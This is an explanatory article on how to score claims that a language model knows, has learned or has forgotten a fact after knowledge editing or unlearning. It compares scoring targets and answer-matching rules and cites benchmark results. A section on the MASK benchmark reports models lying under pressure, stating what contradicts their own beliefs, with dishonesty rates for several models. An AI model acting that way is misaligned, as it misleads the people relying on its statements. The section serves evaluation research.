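# How to score claims about what a language model knows when its facts are edited or unlearned

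## What a claim that a model knows a fact says

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. During training it learns a lot about the world, such as the capitals of countries and the uses of medicines, and it can state much of this when asked. Research on factual recall measures which facts a model can produce. Knowledge editing changes a trained model's answer about a chosen fact while keeping its other answers the same. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has chosen information.

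Researchers in all three fields describe their results in everyday words, saying that a model knows a fact, has learned it, or has forgotten it. To check such a claim, one has to compare the model's answer with a target. The target may be the truth, the text the model trained on, the model's earlier answer, the answer an editor asked for, or the behaviour of another model that was never trained on the fact. These targets sometimes differ, and it is hard to choose among them without knowing what it means to say that a model "knows" a fact.

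### From a fact to a question

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model predicts text. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these through many layers, in which information moves from earlier tokens to later ones. It then outputs a probability for every token that might follow. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real passage, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A later phase, fine-tuning, often uses people's ratings to push the model towards answers that people like.

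An answer of several tokens gets its probability by multiplication. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

A language model gives some probability to every possible answer, including absurd ones, and "the model's answer" is whichever one a decision rule picks from this distribution. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, use the most common rule, which picks the most probable output, or a close approximation when there are too many outputs to compare. Another rule draws an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a wrong capital 41% and the right one 39%. For this same model, the first rule always picks the wrong capital, while the second picks the right one about two times in five.

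Evaluations usually start from a fact triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Namibia, capital, Windhoek). Wikidata5m, the database that Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) used in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, holds over 20 million triples. To test a model on a triple, an evaluator either hides the object and turns the rest into a question ("What is the capital of Namibia?") or a sentence to complete ("The capital of Namibia is"), or presents the whole fact as a statement for the model to label true or false. Some of the resulting prompts are odd, such as "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", which Hase and colleagues built from Wikidata5m. Its wording is unnatural, and it has several correct completions because Good won several awards.

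Translating a triple into a prompt also loses generality. A triple stands for a state of affairs, while a prompt is one string of words, and a model can handle one string and fail on another that means the same. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) reports 101 million triples extracted from a single model. Of the 318,000 triples about spouses, only 8,000 appeared in both directions, although marriage is symmetric. The model may simply not have listed the reverse triples, so the gap does not prove that it would deny them. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) points out that a fixed list of questions cannot reveal anything outside the list.

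### Editing, unlearning and the capital of Namibia

De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BART to answer questions from memory. When asked for the capital of Namibia, it answered "Namibia". After they edited it, it answered "Windhoek". It also gave the new answer to a reworded version of the question, and its answers about other facts didn't change.

A second network did the editing. It takes in the question x, the old answer y and the requested answer a, together with the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter would have to move to make the requested answer more likely. From these it computes a shift, so that the old parameters θ become

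θ′ = θ + g(x, y, a; φ),

where g is the second network and φ its own parameters. De Cao and colleagues trained g to make a likely for the question and its rewordings, on the condition that the model's output probabilities for other questions move by no more than a small margin. They had practical reasons for wanting this: models misremember some facts, and others go out of date when a head of state leaves office or a population grows. But truth appears nowhere in the recipe. The requested answer is whatever the editor writes in, and an editor could aim the same procedure at "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia.

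In unlearning, a developer draws up a forget set of items the model should lose, which may be private, copyrighted or dangerous, and a retain set of items it should keep. Ideally, the model should then behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set, and one standard for this is a reference model trained without that data. Saying that a model has forgotten a fact implies that it once knew it, so claims about forgetting have all the difficulties of claims about knowing. In the Namibia case, BART did not answer "Windhoek" before its edit, so a careless test would count the fact as unlearned.

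### Three claims in one word

If someone reports that the edited model knows that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia, they are making three claims: the model answers "Windhoek" when asked, Windhoek is the capital, and the answer rests on something more stable than a guess.

Saying that a model knows that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia implies that Windhoek is the capital. Most epistemologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, find it overwhelmingly plausible that nobody can know what is false. A traveller can believe that Swakopmund is the capital, but cannot know it. Part of any claim about a model's knowledge is therefore a claim about the world, which examining the model cannot settle. If Namibia moved its government to another city tomorrow, the model's parameters and answers would stay the same, but "the model knows the capital of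 Namibia" would become false.

Technical writing sometimes uses "knowledge" for false answers. *KScope* (2025) sorts a model's answers to a question by whether they are consistent and whether the correct answer is among them, and one of its five categories is "Consistent Wrong Knowledge", which is a contradiction in ordinary English. The category is useful because a model that sticks to a single wrong answer differs from one whose answers vary, but "belief" would describe it better than "knowledge".

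Without good support, a true belief "may as well be a lucky guess", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* puts it. A model can produce an answer to any question, and some of those answers will be right by luck, so evaluators ask more than once. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), for example, counts a fact as known if the right answer comes up at least as often as any other in ten samples. Repeating one question does not test other wordings, though. When Hase and colleagues tried rewordings in 2021, their models gave matching answers to 69.5% of the pairs in one dataset of questions and to only 25.8% of the pairs built from Wikidata5m. In the dataset of questions, consistency was 92% where the model had the original question right and 61% where it had it wrong. These models were small, with about 100 million parameters, and the figures are out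 of date, but it is still worth checking whether a model's right answers stay the same when the question is reworded.

A model's confidence in a fact does not show how stable that belief is. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is the more fragile of the two. To define the stability of a believed statement P, they consider all the other statements x that the model does not reject, and take the share for which the probability of P given x stays above the model's threshold for belief. They estimated this with a classifier trained on the model's internal activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, the probability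 of a belief on its own typically predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs matched for probability, the less stable ones moved more when a user challenged them, in 83% of the combinations of model and subject area. The measure depends on the classifier's accuracy, but its agreement with how the models behaved in conversation is some reason to trust it.

Saying that a model knows a fact should not require its answer to be completely stable, or hardly anything would qualify. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found that some lines of conversational pressure made models reverse or suspend even very well-established claims, although the conversations offered no specific evidence against those claims. Some newer models held out longer. A model that gives way to a persistent user may still answer the plain question correctly every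 time. Requiring an answer to be "more stable than a guess" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it must survive resampling, rewording, or an argument.

### Definitions of knowledge for a machine

On the traditional analysis of knowledge, a person knows that p if p is true, the person believes that p, and the person is justified in believing it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies this analysis to language models, treating belief as a degree of probability and examining how it responds to evidence. The models were accurate and confident when the evidence in the prompt was true, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and wrongly lost confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. Justification is the hardest of the three conditions to apply to a model. A person can usually say where a belief came from, but a model's explanation may not describe the real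 source of its answer.

One option is to use a weaker standard for knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) credits models with "animal knowledge", the philosophers' term for being reliably right without understanding why, but denies them access to the reasons behind what they have learned. On this view, a model transmits what it was trained on, including any inaccuracies. That seems a fair description, but it is hard to apply to a single fact because reliability is measured over many cases. A model that is reliable on the capitals of large countries may be poor on those of small ones, so an evaluator has to decide which cases count as the same process as the question about Namibia.

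Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks inside the model instead. She argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which depends on the causal structure that explains a system's outputs. The system need not be able to state what it knows. This definition fits editing well because editing also intervenes on causes, but it is hard to apply because questions and answers alone can't establish what structure produced the answers.

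Most evaluations use a much weaker standard. In the tradition of testing that Petroni and colleagues began in 2019, a model gets credit for a fact when it completes a sentence or answers a question correctly. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they check only whether the model gives a true answer, not whether that answer is stable, unless the evaluator adds another test. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* calls the definition of model knowledge controversial and describes its own 101 million triples as knowledge only in a minimal, "sui generis" sense, meaning a distinct kind of knowledge that need not break down into belief and justification. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) gives no formal definition and represents a piece of knowledge as the set of inputs and outputs that express it. This sidesteps the philosophical question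 but is useful in practice, because it treats a single question as only one of many ways to express a fact.

### The case for "belief"

Hase and colleagues preferred to speak of beliefs because they wanted to study the beliefs *of* a model rather than the knowledge *in* it. An encyclopedia, for example, contains knowledge but doesn't know anything. They also thought it easier to show that a model believes something than that it has a justified true belief. Finally, they borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that one may call a raccoon's state a "registration" instead of a belief, but anyone who predicts the animal's behaviour from that state will reason just as people reason about beliefs.

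On their account, a system with beliefs should be sensitive to new information, able to combine one belief with others, and logically consistent to some extent. A system can have each of these properties to a greater or lesser degree, and the models of 2021 had them to a low degree. When a model correctly labelled a statement such as "A viper is a vertebrate" as true, it was also right about what follows from it, such as "A viper has a brain", 86% of the time. But when a model rejected the consequence, it rejected the original statement only 17% of the time.

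Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might track the truth because that helps it to predict text. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but still led them to track the truth in some domains because it helps. This is their reply to the standard objection that a model only predicts sequences and so has no beliefs to study, which they say confuses a system's goal with the means it uses. They do not conclude that models have beliefs. They set four standards that an internal representation should meet, each by degrees: it should be accurate where the model ought to be right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in determining the output. Accuracy alone is misleading, as they found in earlier work when they tested classifiers that seemed to read truth from a model's activations. The classifiers were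 over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

The word "belief" is easier to defend for newer models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of them screening patients for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well, ranking pairs of outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The questions tested judgment under uncertainty rather than recall of settled facts, so the result supports saying that capable models have beliefs but doesn't show how to score their answers to factual questions. Smolin and Wilder add that a sceptic could accept these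 results and still deny that a model believes anything.

Some sceptics would avoid saying that a model believes or knows anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models have neither beliefs nor knowledge in the human way, and proposes judging their outputs as knowledge claims. By this standard, "Your package arrives Tuesday" is an unjustified assertion if the system has no tracking data, whatever happens inside it. This works well for judging a single output but is less useful for editing, where the claim is that a change in the model will affect its answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

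"Belief" has a drawback too, because a belief can be false. Reporting that a model believes Windhoek is the capital does not indicate whether the model is right, which is usually what the reader wants to learn about factual recall. Guessing also remains a problem, since not every output expresses a belief. The textbook account in Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* distinguishes belief from disbelief and from suspended judgment, the neutral halfway point. A wrong answer does not show whether a model disbelieves the right answer, suspends judgment about it, or does neither.

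### Before and after the edit

Before the edit, BART did not know that the capital of Namibia was Windhoek, at least by any definition based on the answer it gave. It is much less clear whether BART believed that the capital was Namibia. Its answer, "Namibia", repeats a word from the question, which a model might do when it has no better answer, and a single top answer is not enough to distinguish a stable false belief from the absence of a belief.

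After the edit, the model's answer is true and stays the same when the question is reworded. The model now knows the fact under the thin definition. Whether it knows the fact under the traditional definition depends on what counts as justification. A pupil who learns the capital from a teacher knows it, and the editor supplies the answer much as a teacher does. However, the pupil could have doubted the teacher or noticed a clash with an atlas, whereas the edit set the parameters directly. The procedure had no check that could have rejected a wrong answer such as "Lusaka".

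The edit to "Windhoek" succeeds when scored against either the truth or the editor's request. Comparing it with the model's own earlier answer shows only that the answer changed. If the editor had requested "Lusaka", the truth and the request would also differ, and the evaluator would have to choose between them.

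## Choosing what to score the claim against

De Cao and colleagues scored each edited model in four ways, and the four scores do not all use the same target.

### Four scores and three targets

The *success rate* is the share of edited questions to which the model now gives the requested answer. *Equivalence accuracy* is the same share for rewordings of those questions. *Retain accuracy* is the share of other questions to which the edited model gives the answer it gave before the edit. *Performance deterioration* is the fraction of its accuracy that the model has lost on the test questions for its task:

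performance deterioration = 1 − (accuracy after the edit ÷ accuracy before it).

A model that falls from 50% to 45% has therefore deteriorated by 10% of its original score. Later work renamed the first three scores. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls them reliability, generalizability and locality. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues use "efficacy" for the success of an edit and "specificity" for the preservation of everything else.

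The success rate and equivalence accuracy both take the requested answer as their target, so they measure whether the editing procedure works but not whether the new answer is true. In one experiment, a model labelled claims as true or false, and De Cao and colleagues produced their edit requests by flipping its labels. Wherever the model had been right, a successful edit made it wrong, so even a success rate of 99% would not show that the model was better informed. For question answering, they requested answers that the model had ranked below its first choice. These answers were already fairly probable, which may have made the edits easier than arbitrary corrections would be.

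Performance deterioration uses the gold answer, the answer a dataset lists as correct. This is the natural target for testing whether a model is right, although the dataset may be outdated, incomplete or mistaken. It is a poor target for testing whether an edit left the model's other predictions unchanged. De Cao and colleagues criticized earlier studies for measuring accuracy before and after an edit, or accuracy on the old and revised facts, without checking whether other predictions stayed the same. Accuracy can stay level while predictions change, because new right answers can offset lost ones and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect the score.

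De Cao and colleagues wanted an edit to preserve the model's other answers, even wrong ones, because a company may have analysed and tested the model's predictions extensively before putting it to use, and every unrequested change undoes part of that work. They also wanted the probabilities behind those answers to stay the same, so that systems relying on the probabilities would not need recalibrating.

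Their own results show how far the two targets can diverge. One method they compared, ordinary fine-tuning of all the model's layers on the requested answer, succeeded on every edit in question answering. The model lost only 4.5% of its accuracy, but nearly a third of its other answers changed. Because the true-or-false experiment has only two labels, every change there turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The same method changed 13% of those labels, while accuracy fell by about 2%. If both figures cover the same claims, at least 5 in every 100 labels must have gone from wrong to right, offsetting most of the losses.

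### A hundred unrelated questions

Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions unrelated to a planned edit, and the model answers 40 of them correctly. After the edit, the model keeps 30 of its 40 correct answers. It also changes 30 of its 60 wrong answers, 10 of them to correct ones.

| Before the edit | Unchanged | Changed, now right | Changed, now wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
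| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

The edited model keeps 30 of the original 40 correct answers and gains 10 new ones, so its accuracy is still 40% and its performance deterioration is zero. Only 60 of its 100 answers are the same as before, so its retain accuracy is 60%. Someone who relied on the original 40 correct answers has lost 10 of them, a loss that accuracy doesn't measure.

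Researchers have measured this effect in model compression, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. A compressed model, like an edited one on unrelated questions, should behave as the original did. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) used "flips" for answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, and found them even where accuracy was similar. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) has since examined 1,707 published evaluations of compressed models. In 145 of them, accuracy exactly matched the original model's, but in 128 of those 145 some answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right. That test came from the noisier part of the data, and exact ties are more likely by chance on a test that small.

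Counting flips still understates how many answers changed, because it leaves out wrong answers that turn into other wrong answers. In the invented example, 40 answers changed, but 20 of them went from one wrong answer to another, so counting flips would give only 20 changes.

Studies of editing provide similar but weaker evidence. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that even the worst editing method lowered accuracy on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by only 1.17%, while a comparison with the unedited model's outputs showed much clearer differences between the methods. The two tests used different questions, so the choice of target may not explain the whole difference.

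### Objections to using the model's own answer

A model's own answer can be an unstable target because it depends on how the evaluator obtains it. The model imagined earlier gives a wrong capital a probability of 41% and the right one 39%. If an evaluator samples its answer twice, the two answers will match only about one time in three (0.41² + 0.39² ≈ 0.32, plus a little for the remaining 20%). On questions like this one, an unedited model would appear to have lost about two thirds of its answers. An evaluator who samples should therefore first measure how often the unedited model agrees with itself, then compare the edited model's score with that figure.

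Always taking the most probable answer removes the randomness but makes the score sensitive to small changes in probability. For the same model, moving just over one percentage point of probability from the wrong capital to the right one would change the top answer. De Cao and colleagues found that most of the labels their full method flipped by mistake were ones the model had been unsure about. A probability can also move a long way without changing the label. Liu and colleagues therefore define specificity as the similarity between the model's whole behaviour before and after the edit, and compare the two probability distributions instead of two answers.

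A model's answers also vary with wording, so its own answer to a question is specific to the prompt, including any instructions or examples that come before the question. Giving both models the same prompt makes the comparison fair, but the result holds only for that prompt. Testing how stable a model's answers are can identify the questions on which it has a settled answer to preserve.

A more serious objection is that this target rewards a model for keeping its errors. Suppose one edit leaves all 100 unrelated answers as they were, and another repairs 10 errors and harms nothing. The first scores 100% and the second 90%. If the evaluator cares whether users get correct answers, that ranking is backwards. Still, the repairs were unintended, and an edit about Namibia that improves ten answers about chemistry may damage ten others on the next set of questions. This is a reason to be suspicious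 of the second edit, but it doesn't justify describing the ten corrected answers as damage.

Gold answers are not a reliable substitute for the unedited model's own answers. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B agreed with the gold answer on only about 33% of the specificity questions that Liu and colleagues sampled from a widely used dataset, so for most questions the edit was supposed to preserve an answer the model had not given. *KLOD* (2026), an editing paper, avoids this problem by scoring locality as the share of tokens on which the edited and unedited models' predictions match.

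The best reply to both objections is to report both targets together. Two separate totals don't determine how many right answers the edit preserved. In the invented example, an accuracy that stays at 40% and a retain accuracy of 60% would fit any number from 20 to 40. If the number is 20, the edit has destroyed half of the model's right answers and corrected 20 errors. If it is 40, the edit has only replaced wrong answers with other wrong answers, which few users would mind. An evaluator can remove this ambiguity by publishing the full table, or by reporting the share of answers kept among those originally right (30 of 40, or 75%) separately from the share kept among those originally wrong (30 of 60, or 50%).

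### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

Researchers who study honesty have faced the same choice. A model that states a falsehood may be lying or mistaken, and comparing the statement with the truth cannot show which. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two targets. It measures accuracy by comparing what a model believes with the truth, and honesty by comparing what the model says under pressure with what it believes.

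Each of the 1,500 examples from Ren and colleagues concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. To find out what the model believes, the evaluators ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. They treat the answers as the model's belief if they agree, and otherwise classify the model as having no belief. A second language model reads all the responses and extracts the position each one takes, and a program compares the positions. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

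A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and it lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief. A model that states its false belief is therefore inaccurate but honest. Less intuitively, a model that believes something false but states the truth under pressure counts as lying.

The two targets gave opposite trends across 27 models. Accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models are old and their scores are out of date, but an evaluator who had measured only accuracy and called it honesty would have been wrong about the direction of the honesty trend.

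MASK compares one model's answers under two prompts, whereas retain accuracy compares two models' answers under one prompt. Both methods need the model's own answer to be stable, but they treat unstable answers in opposite ways. An unstable answer is likely to change after an edit and so looks like damage, while in MASK a model without a consistent belief cannot lie and so looks honest. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard acknowledges that the honesty score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear, and reports that about 25 to 35% of responses are evasive or lack a belief. According to a personal blog post, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, the standard scoring counts cases without a consistent belief as inaccurate, so the same uncertainty raises the honesty score and lowers the accuracy score.

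In an invented example, two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. One has a belief in all 100 cases, lies in 50 and scores 50% for honesty. The other has a belief in only 60, lies in 30 and scores 70%. Leaving out the cases without a belief, as Ren and colleagues do in one of their further analyses, would give both models a score of 50%.

The answer a model gives in a neutral setting may also not always be the right one to compare with. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says. If so, a model that contradicts its neutral answer may still be speaking honestly. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim new evidence, but it is hard to rule out that other kinds of prompt have the same effect. Smith and colleagues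 also think it is unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone, since it may only be following the instruction.

How a benchmark treats role-play may change the score greatly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports dishonesty rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. These are the developer's own figures, and because both the models and the grading changed, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from greater honesty.

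### The training text, a reference model and chance

Some facts are invented, so they can't be checked against the real world. Researchers who study how models learn sometimes make up people and biographies so that no other text can have taught the model the answer. If such a dataset states that a novelist called Oda Verhulst was born in Bruges, the training text is the only sensible target. An answer that matches the text suggests that the model has learned its content. But the model may have learned only the sentence, and fail to output her name when asked which novelist in the dataset was born in Bruges.

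For real facts, the training text is a misleading standard wherever it is wrong. It may also contradict itself, in which case the evaluator has to decide which passage counts. Ren and colleagues recount that on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Still larger models later reversed the trend. The larger of the early models knew less when scored against the truth, but they might well have scored higher than the smaller ones against a training text full of popular errors. An outside evaluator usually cannot score a commercial model against its training text, because the developer has not published it.

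When the claim is about forgetting, the right target is a reference model trained without the forget set. The true answers are a bad substitute because the reference model may also get some of them right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it answers 12 of 50 questions about the forget set correctly because it guessed some answers and learned others from the rest of its training data. An unlearned model that gets 12 right matches the reference, while one that gets none right does not, even though counting wrong answers would make the second model look better.

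Reference models have drawbacks too. Training one takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Two reference models trained on the same data from different random starting points will answer some questions differently, and an unlearned model should not have to match either one more closely than they match each other. Matching a reference model's answers also covers only the questions asked, so it cannot prove that the information is gone.

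Chance is the score a model would get with no relevant information, so it is a useful baseline for testing whether a model has any information about a fact. On a test with four options per question, chance is 25%. A score of 30 out of 100 is weak evidence of knowledge, because the standard deviation for blind guessing is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3, and guessing will usually score between about 17 and 33. A score far below chance is evidence that the model does have information. If it picks an option every time and is never right in 100 questions, something in it must be steering it away from the right answers. Such a score after unlearning is a warning that the model has learned to avoid the answers rather than lost them.

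Chance is too low a baseline because guesses are seldom random. On open questions, picking at random from all possible answers would almost never succeed, so nearly any score looks like knowledge. A model asked for someone's nationality can do much better than that by always naming a populous country or by guessing from the surname. A fairer baseline is the score of the best guess a model could make without knowing anything about the person beyond their name.

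### From purpose to target

An evaluator who knows what the result is for can usually find the target in the table below. The last column gives a figure or fact that makes the score harder to misread.

| Purpose | Target | What to publish with the score |
|---|---|---|
| To see whether a model's answers are true | Gold answer | The source and date of the gold answers |
| To see whether a model learned a dataset | Training text | The same model's score before it trained on the dataset |
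| To see whether an edit took hold | Requested answer | Whether the requested answers are true |
| To see whether an edit left other answers alone | Own answer before the edit | The table of right or wrong against changed or unchanged, and how often the unedited model agrees with itself |
| To see whether an edited model is as accurate as before | Gold answer, before and after the edit | The numbers of right answers gained and lost |
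| To see whether a model says what it believes | Own answer to a neutral question | The share of cases without a consistent belief |
| To see whether a model behaves as if it had never seen some data | Reference model | How far two reference models agree with each other |
| To see whether a model has any information about a fact | Chance | The score of the best guess made without knowing the subject |

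## Deciding whether an answer matches

An evaluator who has chosen a target still has to decide which answers match it. A model asked for the capital of Namibia might answer "Windhoek", "Windhoek Windhoek Windhoek", or "Windhoek, though some people say Swakopmund", and evaluators who agree on the target can score these answers differently. Editing research mostly relies on four matching rules, which can give the same model different scores.

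### One edit under four rules

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model give "Lusaka" as the capital of Namibia. Suppose also that the tokenizer splits "Lusaka" into "L", "us" and "aka", and "Windhoek" into "Wind" and "hoek". Given the prompt "The capital of Namibia is", the edited model assigns a probability of 35% to "a" as the next token, 30% to "L" and 20% to "Wind". When it generates text by always taking the most probable token, it produces "a city in southern Africa, a long way from Lusaka".

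In *top choice under teacher forcing*, the evaluator feeds the model the prompt and the target together and checks whether each target token is the most probable one at its position. Liu and colleagues explain that a single pass through the model yields all these predictions. Here "L" fails because "a" is more probable. The evaluator supplies "L" anyway, and the model then gives "us" a probability of 90%. After "Lus" it gives "aka" 99%. Two of the three tokens pass, so the score is 0.67.

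*Likelihood comparison* compares the probabilities of the requested answer and the old one, and ignores all other outputs. The requested answer, "Lusaka", has probability 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.27, and the old answer, "Windhoek", has probability 0.20 × 0.99 ≈ 0.20. The edit counts as a success because the requested answer is more probable.

*Text search* checks whether a fixed length of freely generated text contains the target or one of its listed aliases. The text contains "Lusaka", so the edit again counts as a success.

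A *judge model* is a second language model that reads the question, the target and the generated text, and decides whether the text gives the target as the answer. A competent judge would score this text 0 because it never names Lusaka as the capital. The earlier scores for the same edit were 0.67, 1 and 1.

### Four editors on CounterFact

In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik measured how much the choice of rule matters. They drew 2,048 examples from each of four editing datasets that use different rules. zsRE uses top choice, averaged over the tokens of each answer. CounterFact, whose edits replace true answers with false ones, uses likelihood comparison. MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which also test whether the model's answers reflect the consequences of an edit, use text search with aliases. Pohl and colleagues applied top choice and text search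 to all four datasets, but likelihood comparison only to CounterFact, since the others don't consistently supply a pair of candidate answers.

They tested four editors, making 16 edits at a time. MEMIT calculates changes to the parameters of selected layers, and LoRA trains a small set of added parameters. The other two leave the model alone and put the new facts in the prompt: the in-context editor inserts the whole batch, while the context retriever inserts only the four facts that most resemble the question. The models were GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion. Both are old and weak, so the scores themselves say little about editing today, but the disagreements between the rules are still instructive. These are the CounterFact results for GPT-J, with text search covering 20 generated tokens:

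| Rule | Unedited model | Context retriever | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 0.095 | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.312 | 0.356 |
| Likelihood comparison | 0.614 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| Text search | 0.200 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.462 | 0.442 |

MEMIT ranks first among the editors by likelihood comparison, the rule its developers chose for this dataset, and last by top choice. Pohl and colleagues write that it also ranks last by text search, but in their tables LoRA scores lower on both models.

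The unedited model scores 0.614 by likelihood comparison, probably because many of CounterFact's test questions concern subjects other than the edited one, where the old answer is still right and no edit has disturbed the model's answers. For example, one edit changes the composer Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris, and a test question then asks where Carlo Rovelli worked, expecting "Pittsburgh". LoRA's score of 0.688 is only 0.074 higher than the unedited model's.

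On RippleEdits, all four editors beat the unedited GPT-J when answers are scored by top choice (0.502 to 0.626, against 0.353), but all four fall below it when answers are scored by text search (0.475 to 0.537, against 0.543). The same reversal appears on GPT2-XL. Someone could therefore use the same edited models to report either that every editor helps or that none does.

### Likelihood comparison and broken models

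According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), studies typically define a successful edit as one that makes the requested answer more probable than the original. An edit can meet this definition even when both probabilities are tiny. If it damages a model so badly that the requested answer, "Lusaka", has a probability of one in a million and the original, "Windhoek", one in two million, it still counts as a success, even though the model will output neither.

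Something like this seems to have happened to MEND, an editor that, like De Cao and colleagues' method, trains a second network to compute parameter changes. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MEND succeeded on 51.5% of them by likelihood comparison. Under a strict text search, which requires the first 50 generated tokens to contain the new answer and not the old one, it succeeded on 1.8%, compared with 1.3% for the unedited model.

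MEND's edits had most likely wrecked the model, so the likelihood comparison was ranking two answers the model would never produce. Its likelihood scores were 49.3% on reworded questions and 50.1% on questions the edits should have left alone, so all three likelihood scores are close to the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. When scored by generated text on the questions the edits should have left alone, MEND got 1.3%, compared with 48.1% for the unedited model. The strict rule could be satisfied, since MEMIT reached 90.9% under it.

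Comparing answers by probability also tends to favour short names over long ones, for reasons unrelated to the edit, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens reduces this bias, though it can favour long names whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

Likelihood comparison can detect a shift too small to change what the model writes, which may be what a researcher studying the mechanism of an edit wants to see. But it is a poor basis for telling a user what the edited model will answer.

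### From 96% to 39%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked why editing methods that looked nearly perfect in published tests did badly at correcting real errors. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from three established question sets and used only the questions a model got wrong before editing. They made single edits with six methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and scored the results in two ways.

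Editing researchers usually presented the question alone, used teacher forcing, and reported the share of the target's tokens that matched. Yang and colleagues instead put a short instruction before the question, let the model write to a natural stopping point, and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the answer was right. The average success rate on QAEdit fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. It also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the difficulty of QAEdit's new questions can't explain most of the drop.

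To find out what did, they tested one model, Llama 3 8B, on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one part of the test at a time. The results below form a sequence, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME is the method that MEMIT extends, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
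| Question alone, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Let the model generate freely | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Replace the share of matching tokens with a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Stop cutting the answer at the target's length | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

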